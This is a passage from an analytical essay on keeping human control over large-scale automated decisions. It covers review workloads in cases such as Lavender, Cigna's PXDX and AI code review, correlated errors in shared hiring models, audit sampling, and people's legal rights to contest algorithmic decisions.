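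Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than official approval, should discipline AI companies. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to check its models early, and it may know better than a legislator how long that takes. But courts award damages after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible or exceeds what the company can pay. Financial incentives also don't guarantee that anyone will notice warnings. Knight's staff overlooked 97 of them even though the company's own money was at risk.

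## Control when decisions number in the millions

People can also lose control of a slow system if it makes more decisions than they can examine. Even if the benefits agency's program spent a week on each claim, the agency's 50 reviewers would have only 75,000 hours a year for 1,000,000 decisions, or 4.5 minutes each. Suppose that a proper review, in which someone reads the documents and perhaps phones the claimant, takes 45 minutes. The reviewers would have time for 100,000 of these a year. To review every claim this way, the agency would need 500 reviewers.

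If it can't hire them, it has to either review most claims badly or leave most unreviewed. Bad reviews are easier to hide, because a person still approves every decision.

### Targets, insurance claims and code

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers described the system, which had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Dawn, a newspaper that republished the investigation. One source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (Longreads, 2024). At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

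The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this picture. They say that Lavender is a database, not an AI system that identifies militants, according to The Conversation. They also say that their rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. They told the Guardian that they attack only military targets and operatives and follow the rules on proportionality. These replies leave open how long an examination took in practice. Outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI.

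The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna is firmer because it includes company records, which the non-profit news organisation ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. A Cigna program called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

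Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It added that patients had already received the treatment, so a denial affected only who paid. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued the company in California, accusing it of failing to review claims properly.

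Cost may explain why Cigna did not hire more doctors. It added a nerve test to the PXDX list after estimating in 2014 that this would let it deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, those denials would have cost more than $3.5 million to process, so they saved money only if no doctor read the files.

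The third case is a company that set out in June 2025 to double its software developers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Ten months into the effort, the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21. The company's total had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

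The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and the number of reviewers had grown by roughly the same factor. Each reviewer apparently did as much careful reading as before and approved far more pull requests without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

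It is unclear whether the software got worse. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, but many defects don't lead to a reversal, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality. They do not name the company, so it has made no public reply.

Public AI code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 percent before agentic tools arrived to below 30 percent. Because the share was already low before those tools arrived,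 automation can't be the whole explanation.

Cigna designed its process so that doctors would not need to open a file, whereas review at the software company became less thorough as the work grew. The consequences also differ, since a company can undo a bad code change and an insurer can pay a bill late, but nobody can undo a bombing.

### One fault in many decisions

Scale changes the pattern of mistakes as well as the workload. Fifty clerks who decide claims independently make different mistakes. One may be too strict about missing signatures, while another misreads foreign pension statements. If a program misreads those statements, it does so for everyone who submits one. When one fault produces the same mistake in many decisions, it is called correlated error.

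Two offices with the same average number of errors can face very different risks. If an office makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, its yearly total of errors will almost always be within a few hundred of 20,000. An office using a program that makes no errors in nine years out of ten and 200,000 in the tenth has the same average, but staff hired to correct 20,000 errors a year would be overwhelmed in the tenth year.

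Correlated errors are easier to correct once someone finds the fault, because one repair fixes them all. Until then, they are harder on the people they affect. If one clerk wrongly refuses a claim, another clerk might approve it, but a program will usually refuse it again if the claimant resubmits the same papers.

### When arbitrary decisions become a moral wrong

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman asked when this kind of repetition wrongs someone. They mainly considered hiring and lending, where no law specifies who should get the job or the loan. They called a decision arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces.

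Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. A rejected applicant could object to the arbitrariness only by claiming that employers owe applicants a duty to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why employers would owe them that. An employer who rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong lies in the reason for the rejection, not in its inefficiency.

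If most employers use the same tool, however, someone it misjudges loses access to a large part of the labour market. That is a serious harm and needs a justification. Using an arbitrary tool has no justification, since it doesn't even serve the employers. Using one that does serve them has some, but perhaps not enough. For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem is therefore systematic exclusion, and its seriousness depends on how many employers share the tool and how much the opportunity matters.

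They propose adding some randomness. Several models are often about equally accurate but wrong about different people. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model finds all of them except Juan while another finds all except Alice. If employers choose between the models at random for each decision, Juan and Alice will both get some interviews, and the employers will lose little or nothing.

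This argument does not fit the benefits agency well. The law defines who is entitled to a benefit, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs an entitled claimant. The claimant also has no other agency to apply to. Randomness would not be a fair remedy, because nobody should have to depend on chance to receive money that the law already grants them.

### Evidence that shared models reject the same people

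*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) stud, about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends those who play like the employer's current staff. pymetrics keeps the results and reuses them if the person applies for another job within 330 days.

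pymetrics did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, on average. If rejections at that rate were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied for four jobs would fail to get a recommendation for any of them. The actual figure was 10 percent. For people who applied for ten jobs it was 4 percent, when independence would predict well under 0.1 percent. These predictions are rough because positions differ, but a more exact comparison by Bommasani and colleagues also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

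However, a varied set of good models would also reject some of the same weak applicants, so the excess does not prove that pymetrics misjudged anyone. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. The number rejected everywhere matched what chance would predict, but the researchers had tried to make the résumés equally appealing, which removed a common reason for employers to agree.

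Buying from different vendors may help only partly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considered ten firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 6 percent of applicants would get no interviews if the firms ranked people independently, compared with 75 percent if they all used one ranking. In the paper's simulations with real models, many more applicants got no interviews when firms shared one model than when they used different models, even ones from the same company.

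A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm to hire has to take the runner-up. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it may have a different first choice, who is on average better than a runner-up. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better for itself by using the shared ranking, although the two would hire better people overall if neither did.

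### The critics' case

Raghavan later became less concerned. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whatever methods the employers use. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

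Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can bring in more information, but show that a single algorithm averaging many assessments can do even better, though it may be impractical to build. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

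The argument about a fixed number of places is persuasive for jobs. But Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that more people miss out under a shared algorithm if everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Benefits, insurance claims and many loans work roughly this way. For example, when an insurer wrongly denies one patient's claim, no other patient gets the money instead.

They also doubt that the same people would miss out year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and better work. That depends on the algorithm, since someone who did badly at the pymetrics games could not improve their result for 330 days.

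### Sampling the whole set

Even if reviewers can't check every decision, people can control the whole set by measuring how often the program is wrong and acting on the result. Suppose the agency picks 1,000 decisions at random and reviews each for 45 minutes. This takes 750 hours, or 1 percent of the reviewers' time. If 2 percent of the program's decisions are wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

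1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 percentage points. The agency would learn that somewhere between 11,000 and 29,000 of its decisions are probably wrong, which is enough to tell a tolerable year from a disastrous one.

A sample of this size is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 500 of the 1,000,000 people, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

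so the agency would miss the fault about 61 percent of the time. Even if the sample did include one of the 500, a reviewer would see that case among about 20 ordinary errors and might not suspect a pattern. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the agency would have to review about 6,000 files.

Measuring an error rate does not reduce it. According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the Israeli army approved Lavender for extensive use after Israeli intelligence checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that 90 percent were accurate. If that figure held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. On this account, the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and accepted that error rate. The check may have been unreliable if it used the same poor information as the system. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools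 the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Monitoring by group

A fault that affects few people overall may be common within one group. Suppose all 500 people affected belong to a group of 5,000 claimants with foreign pensions. A random sample of 50 files from that group would miss the fault only about once in 200 times, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005. With the same 1,000 reviews, the agency could check 20 such groups, but it would have to guess which ones to check.

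In the hiring study, the overall average hid disparities in individual positions. Under American guidelines, regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all pymetrics applications, the rate was 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants.

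More detailed comparisons produce more false alarms. If the agency checks 200 groups and flags any difference that chance would produce one time in 20, it should expect about ten alarms even if nothing is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the share of failing positions from 17.6 to 10.6 percent. Monitoring is also impossible for groups that the records don't identify, and the researchers did not know the race of about 60 percent of applicants.

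One organisation's figures also can't show who gets rejected everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that biases shared by language models cause job applicants from some groups to be rejected everywhere more often than others. A difference between groups isn't necessarily an error, though, because one group may include more people who don't qualify. Somebody still has to read the files to find out whether the difference comes from errors.

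### Choosing which decisions to review

The agency can correct more errors if its reviewers focus on claims that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a risk score picks out 100,000 claims that contain half of all errors. The table assumes that reviewers still correct 60 percent of wrong decisions and spoil 5 percent of right ones, as in the earlier example, although having 45 minutes per claim should improve both rates.

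| Claims that people review | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 49,000 | 57,000 |
| 100,000 at random | 2,000 | 1,200 | 4,900 | 23,700 |
| The 100,000 riskiest | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 18,500 |

Only the last arrangement leaves fewer wrong decisions than the 20,000 the program makes by itself. The agency could do still better by considering how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is, so that a refusal that would leave someone with no income comes before a small overpayment.

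A risk score relies on what the agency already knows about errors, so it can miss unfamiliar ones. If the program mishandles foreign pension statements without flagging any uncertainty, those claims will look safe. The agency should therefore reserve some of its reviews for randomly chosen claims, which can reveal errors the score misses.

### Releasing changes in stages

Any update to the program can introduce a new fault, so the agency could let each new version decide 10,000 claims before it takes over the rest. A fault that wrongly refused one claimant in a hundred would then affect about 100 people, instead of 10,000 over a year. A random sample of 300 of the 10,000 claims would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrongful refusal. The rarer fault would affect only about five people at this stage, and reviewers would probably miss it.

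They could find it by running the old and new versions on last year's claims and reading only the files on which the two disagree. If there were 2,000, reading them would take 1,500 hours. If a new fault changed 500 decisions, all 500 would be among those files. This is an advantage of software, since nobody can ask a clerk to decide a million old claims again. Bommasani and colleagues used this advantage to run 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and found that even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations.

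However, such a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. It also provides little evidence about new kinds of claim, so the agency still needs a trial on real claims.

### Using AI to check AI

A second AI system could check all 1,000,000 decisions and send the doubtful ones to people. If it flagged 90 percent of the program's errors and 5 percent of its correct decisions, reviewers would receive 67,000 files. Reading them at 45 minutes each would take about 50,000 hours. At their usual rates, the reviewers would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 20,000 to about 11,650.

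This calculation assumes that the checker has no particular difficulty detecting the program's errors. If the two systems learned from similar data, the checker might be unable to detect half of them. It would then flag 58,000 files instead of 67,000 and miss 11,000 errors instead of 2,000. The agency might conclude from the smaller number of flags that the program had improved.

People therefore have to check some of the decisions that both systems passed. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 2 errors if the checker worked as intended, and about 12 if it tended to make the same mistakes as the program. People also have to decide what counts as an error. If the agency's rulebook misstates the law, two programs that follow it will agree and both be wrong.

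He and his colleagues recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and record which code people no longer read. Without that record, a company can't tell whether its automated reviewers handle only routine changes or also the ones that could do the most damage.

### Whether statistical control fails the individual

A claimant who has wrongly lost their income gains nothing from learning that 98 percent of the agency's decisions are right. All these methods control the average quality of decisions, so the agency might run them perfectly without anyone ever looking at this claimant's file.

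A defender of statistical methods can answer that reviewing every case would not protect the claimant either, because reviewers miss many errors and can add more than they correct. If a statistical method leaves fewer people wrongly refused, each claimant has a better chance of a correct decision, judged before anyone knows whose cases will go wrong.

Checking samples and reversing errors quickly is a good answer for people who want control for the sake of safety, but a much weaker one when someone owes a particular person a judgment. An officer who relies on a list that is 90 percent accurate knows how reliable the list is overall, but Article 36 calls for a judgment about the specific attack, which a sample of other people can't provide. California similarly requires insurers to give claims a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". No developer has a comparable right to have a colleague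 read a pull request, so samples and quick reversals may be enough for most code.

The benefits agency owes claimants a low error rate and some way to have their own case considered. If it reviewed the 67,000 flagged files and spent another 1,500 hours on random samples, half from the whole set and half from particular groups, it would have about 23,000 hours left. That would be enough time for 45-minute reviews for 31,000 people who say their decision is wrong. Many of them will know facts about their case that neither program has.

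## Challenge by the people affected as a form of control

The benefits agency has enough time left to hear 31,000 people who say the decision about them is wrong. Whether being heard gives them any control depends on how the agency must respond. If staff can file an objection without answering it, the claimant has only expressed an opinion. Contestation is a challenge by an affected person, or someone acting for them, that the decision-maker must answer and that can change the decision. An affected person is anyone a system makes a decision about, whether or not they use it.

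Suppose the agency's program refuses Maria's claim because a bank record shows that she has too much in savings. The money is her mother's. Maria manages the account because her mother has dementia, but the record doesn't show that.

An explanation would tell Maria that her savings were the reason, but it would not oblige anyone to reconsider. If she complained, the agency might apologise for the tone of its letter and leave the refusal in place. In a human review, an official would look at her case again, but would probably refuse her again if they saw only the same bank record. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) concludes from earlier research that human review is true contestation only if the person and the official can exchange arguments about the case. An appeal, usually to a higher official or a tribunal, is one formal way to contest a decision. But some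 appeals consider only whether staff followed the procedure, and Maria's evidence would not count in those. Compensation might pay her for a year of hardship without correcting the program.

Contestation also differs from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the decision was right, while contestation starts from the belief that it was wrong. In Maria's case, the recourse advice would be to reduce her savings, but that money is not hers to spend.

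Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Maria's statement that the account is her mother's should be enough to start a review, but the agency could reasonably ask for a letter from the bank before it overturns the decision. If an agency demands the letter before it will look at the case, it shuts out people who don't yet know what they need to prove.

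### The parts of a working challenge

| Part | What Maria needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter telling her about the decision, the program's role and her right to object | She finds out when no money arrives |
| Reasons | The savings figure and its source | She has to guess what to dispute |
| A route | A form, phone number or office she can use without a lawyer | Her evidence reaches nobody |
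| A decision-maker able to reverse the decision | An official who can consider new evidence and overrule the program | A sympathetic official repeats the refusal |
| A deadline | A date by which the agency must answer | The agency can refuse her by staying silent |
| Suspension of the harm | Payments that continue, or an emergency payment, until she has an answer | She wins after losing her home |

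If one part of a challenge process is missing, the other parts can be useless. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge can fail. People may get no reasons, or reasons they can't test. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or a forum with no standards for deciding who should win. They may also win and find that nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the organisation must not be free to choose which challenges it hears, and that reviewers need a guaranteed right to see the record.

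American credit card law has nearly all these parts. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) study this law as one of four examples in *The Right to Contest AI*. They classify rights to contest along two axes. One runs from rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, to standards, which announce a right and leave the details for later. The other runs from rights that concern only procedure to rights that also give people specific grounds for winning. The credit card law is a detailed rule with specific grounds. The GDPR's right to contest is much closer to a bare standard. A standard can fit many kinds of decision, but it often leaves the details to the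 organisation that people want to challenge.

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics to learn what people want from such a right. Many submitters wanted a legally enforceable right, with a remedy such as a new decision or compensation, and a process that was clear, affordable and easy to use. Most submitters proposed using the complaint bodies, tribunals and courts that already deal with human decisions, and many assumed that the reviewer would be human. Only a few mentioned that human reviewers can be biased or too slow. Most of the submissions came from universities and businesses, so they are weak evidence of what people like Maria want.

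### Finding out what to dispute

Researchers most often propose counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have produced a different result, such as an income $5,000 higher. These are easy to produce and understand, but they often don't give people the information they need to challenge a decision. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know about factors they can change, such as work experience, while someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about factors they can't easily change, such as race and sex.

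The number of possible explanations can also become unmanageable. Huang and Grote imagine a model that would still reject an applicant if either their race or their sex were changed, but would accept them if both were changed to make them a white man. Finding this requires testing both changes together. With ten such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations of changes, and a company could choose to disclose only the harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choice, and Stewart proposes a similar right. Neither proposal would require the company to reveal the model's inner workings, but people could use the answers to learn how to cheat.

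Even a suspicious answer may not show that a particular decision was wrong. If a loan model would have been more willing to lend someone a larger sum, it is probably mistaken somewhere, but the refusal may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should overturn a decision:

- equally good models disagree about the person;
- the model used incorrect information, and the correct information leads to a different result;
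- the person supplies a relevant fact that the model did not consider, and that fact changes the result.

Maria's evidence is of the last kind. Suppose 100 claimants have records like hers, and 30 of them are entitled to benefits because the money belongs to a relative. The program refuses all 100 and is wrong 30 times. If 25 of the 30 can prove whose money it is, the agency can pay them and will be wrong only 5 times.

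Freiesleben and colleagues state a general theorem about extra evidence. If a decision-maker estimates the probabilities correctly both with and without the evidence, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, using the evidence will not increase the expected number of wrong decisions. If the decision-maker treats one kind as worse, the number of mistakes may rise, but their expected total, weighted by how bad each one is, will not. In practice, agencies misjudge evidence, and claimants will mostly send evidence that helps them.

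### Why a challenge can be control

The argument for counting challenge as a form of control starts from tracking, the condition that a system responds to the relevant people's reasons. The people affected are the only ones who know some of these reasons, so a system can't respond to them without a way to receive them. By challenging a decision, people can give their reasons to someone who can change it.

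*How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why designers can't collect every relevant reason in advance. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before acting. This robot has established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is considering how the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes.

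Designers of AI systems also can't consider everything, and they don't know in advance what they can safely leave out. Asking people helps, but designers may ask the wrong people, and circumstances change. For example, navigation software has sent drivers through California wildfires. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that challenges can reveal what designers missed, but that this helps only if designers then change the system. They are writing about aligning AI with human values, but the argument also applies to tracking.

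Maria has some control because the agency has a duty to answer her. She can't decide her own claim, but she can force the agency to decide it again and deal with her reason. A supervisor with a stop button has similarly limited power, since they can interrupt the system without choosing what happens next. A critic could say that Maria is only a source of information, because an anonymous survey might also have told the agency that people manage accounts for relatives. But the agency would have no duty to answer a survey response.

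However, challenges give the agency only partial tracking. The agency's system depends on people who object, just as the shared car depends on an alert driver. If two out of three wrongly refused claimants give up, the system never responds to their reasons. People also rarely challenge mistakes in their own favour, so challenges will reveal few overpayments.

### When the harm comes first

A challenge normally comes after the decision, and sometimes after the damage. If Maria will lose her home in 21 days, a careful answer in 30 days is too late.

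Suspending the decision can solve this when an agency wants to take away something a person already has. New York City once stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. As *contestability and law* recounts, Kelly and others sued, and in 1970 the US Supreme Court upheld their complaint. The Court required a hearing before payments were stopped, because someone with no other income may have nothing to live on while they wait. Suspension is harder to apply to a new claimant like Maria, who has no payments to continue. The agency could pay her a basic amount until it answers, though it might never get the money back.

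People can also challenge a system before anyone uses it. Alfrink and colleagues recommend involving affected groups early, using methods that treat conflict between groups as normal instead of pushing for agreement. Participants could serve for a short time, like jurors, or sit on an elected board. If the agency had invited carers, one of them might have mentioned accounts like the one Maria manages.

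Such early challenges have their own weaknesses. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and hard to change once they know more. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can also become "participation theater", in which people speak but nobody with power has to listen.

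Alfrink and colleagues therefore want challenges to be possible throughout a system's life. Their framework has five features that designers can build into a system:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second program, run by someone else, that sends disagreements to a person;
- controls that let people correct or override a decision, or add information to it;
- explanations of the decision, including why the organisation considers it justified;
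- a way to request human review;
- documents and other tools that let outsiders examine the whole system.

Alfrink and colleagues add six practices for the organisation. It should assess likely harms at the start, involve affected groups in development, check quality before release, check it again after release, train the system's users, and accept outside oversight. They drew the framework from published research and call it preliminary, so it lists plausible measures but does not show that they work.

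### Correcting the case but not the rule

Maria may win her challenge, and the program may still refuse the next carer for the same reason. This happened with Australia's automated "robo-debt" scheme, which continued after a tribunal had overturned individual debts. Lyons and colleagues also cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which reported that governments have pointed to their appeals processes as a reason not to reform their systems. A right to challenge can help protect a bad rule, because the people most likely to press for change get their money and stop complaining.

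The best reply is to require the agency, after each successful challenge, to check whether the same fault affected anyone else and correct those cases without waiting for more objections. This is easier with software than with clerks because software repeats the same error across similar cases, so the agency can search for every claim the fault would have affected. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that individual challenges can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

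To find the cause, Kuilman and colleagues suggest that designers check whether the program lacks relevant data, has the wrong goal, or draws the wrong patterns from good data. In Maria's case the data don't show whose money is in the account, so the agency could add a question to its form.

Some challenges should not change the rule, because the person's case is unusual or because other people have good reasons to oppose the change. Challengers are also not representative, so if the agency adjusted its program only in response to them, it might serve confident, well-informed claimants better and better while neglecting everyone else. Random samples can help correct for this.

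### Putting the work on the people least able to do it

Maria has to understand the letter, find the right form, get evidence from a bank and keep going if nobody answers, all while she has no income and is caring for her mother. Some claimants can't read the letter. In a submission quoted by Lyons and colleagues, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, observes that people's ability to use such rights varies with their knowledge, resources and time.

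Charities, unions and lawyers can do much of this work for individuals, or bring one case for a whole group. Groups can also find problems that no individual could see. One rejected applicant can't tell whether a recruitment program discriminates against women, but 500 applicants who compare their results may be able to. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeals so that people can find others in the same position.

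The law can also move some of the work to the organisation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation should have to show that its decision was fair, rather than the person having to show that it was unfair. In the most serious cases, the agency could start a review itself by phoning everyone a refusal would leave with nothing and asking whether their record is right. Such a call would have found the mistake in Maria's case in a few minutes.

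These measures reduce the burden but don't remove it. An organisation acting for a group also chooses which cases to bring, and may prefer those it can win or publicise. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestation should be the last line of defence, behind lawful design, consultation, auditing and monitoring. That seems right for errors the agency could have found without Maria's help, but there may be no earlier line of defence for facts that only she knows, unless somebody asks her.

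### The operator's power to challenge

Operators can contest a system's outputs too. The philosophers Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman (2025) argue that designers have a duty to make this "operator contestability" possible, because it isn't fair to make operators answer for decisions they had no means to dispute. Operators need access to "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an output. A defeater may be evidence that the output rests on poor grounds, such as data from a faulty sensor, or that the output is false. Operators also need the authority and mental capacity to act on defeaters.

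This would help the agency's clerks, but it does not replace Maria's right to challenge. The clerk can stop a mistake before the letter goes out but doesn't know about Maria's mother, while Maria, who does, normally sees only the result. Their interests also differ, because the clerk works for the agency and may want to finish the day's files, while Maria needs the money and may also want to challenge what the clerk did.

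Occasionally, the people who use a system are also the people it evaluates. Lyons and colleagues describe a system that scores how well psychotherapists conduct their sessions. Because the therapists have both roles, they have the expertise to dispute its scores and a personal reason to do so. Most people evaluated by a system have no such access to it.

### Rights to challenge and to an explanation

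European and British law give people several separate rights, none of which contains all the parts of a working challenge.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Significant, solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
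| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant, solely automated decisions | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what information Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.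 A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court linked this explanation to the right to contest, since people can hardly dispute a decision they don't understand. But the Court's suggestion about different data is a counterfactual explanation, with the limits described above. It would help someone whose income the company had recorded wrongly, but might not help someone who suspects discrimination unless the company also had to disclose what would have happened if their sex or nationality had been different. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support broader rights, including limited testing of the model and a chance to submit new facts.

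Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. However, it gives the person affected a right only to an explanation. To get a new decision, they would have to use some other law.

Maria may also be unable to rely on Article 22(3), because it covers automated decisions based on a contract or consent, and a benefits agency usually relies on a law that permits such decisions. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so she may have to depend on ordinary rights to appeal against government decisions.

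The GDPR generally gives organisations a month to say what they have done about a request, with up to two more months for complicated cases. None of the four provisions suspends the decision in the meantime, so someone due to lose their home in 21 days could lose it before the organisation has to respond.

### From prohibition to challenge

Britain's reform largely replaces a prohibition with a right to challenge, except for decisions that use sensitive data. The main protection now applies after the decision instead of before it.

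There is a good case for this trade, because the prohibition encouraged organisations to pretend that people were making decisions and sent reviewers to cases that nobody disputed. Challenges direct reviewers to decisions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 8,000 of the agency's 31,000 challengers received a wrong decision. If reviewers correct 60 percent of these errors and wrongly reverse 5 percent of the other 23,000 decisions, they correct 4,800 errors and add 1,150. The agency ends the year with 16,350 wrong decisions, compared with 20,000 without review and 57,000 when the same reviewers check every claim.

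The argument against relying on a right of challenge is that it protects only people who receive the notice, understand it and have the strength to respond, while a prohibition, as the SCHUFA ruling confirmed, also protects people who never object. A right of challenge also lets the organisation act first. A company that expects few objections saves money by automating and loses little when it has to reverse a decision.

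The two systems differ less than these arguments imply, because the European prohibition has wide exceptions, and people affected by decisions that fall within them may also have to rely on a challenge.

The trade seems acceptable when a mistake is easy to notice and reverse, as with a refused phone contract. It is much harder to justify when a refusal leaves someone without food or shelter. For those decisions, the law could keep the prohibition or require the organisation to hear the person before the decision takes effect.

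### When nobody can reverse the decision

An army can't give notice to someone it intends to kill, because the person would escape. Without notice, the person can't learn the reasons, present evidence or wait for an answer, and no later decision can bring them back. Their family may obtain an inquiry, compensation or a change in the rules that could save other people, but none of these gives anyone control over the strike that has already happened.

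An army could appoint an officer to argue against each proposed target. This would be a useful check, because the officer might find weak intelligence or an outdated photograph. But the officer can't ask the target anything. If an algorithm classified a man as a combatant because of the long object on his shoulder, he would know that it was a rolled-up carpet but would have no chance to tell anyone before the strike.

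A person killed in an attack has no chance to object, whether a machine or a human officer chose the target. The lack of a challenge therefore doesn't by itself show that machines are worse than people at choosing targets, but it does mean that contestation can't be part of every kind of meaningful human control. Where a decision is irreversible and the affected person can't speak beforehand, all the control has to come before the action, from the people who choose the target, check the facts and can still call off the attack. They also have to allow for what they would have learned from a challenge, so if they can't rule out that an object is something harmless, such as a carpet, they have a reason not to fire.

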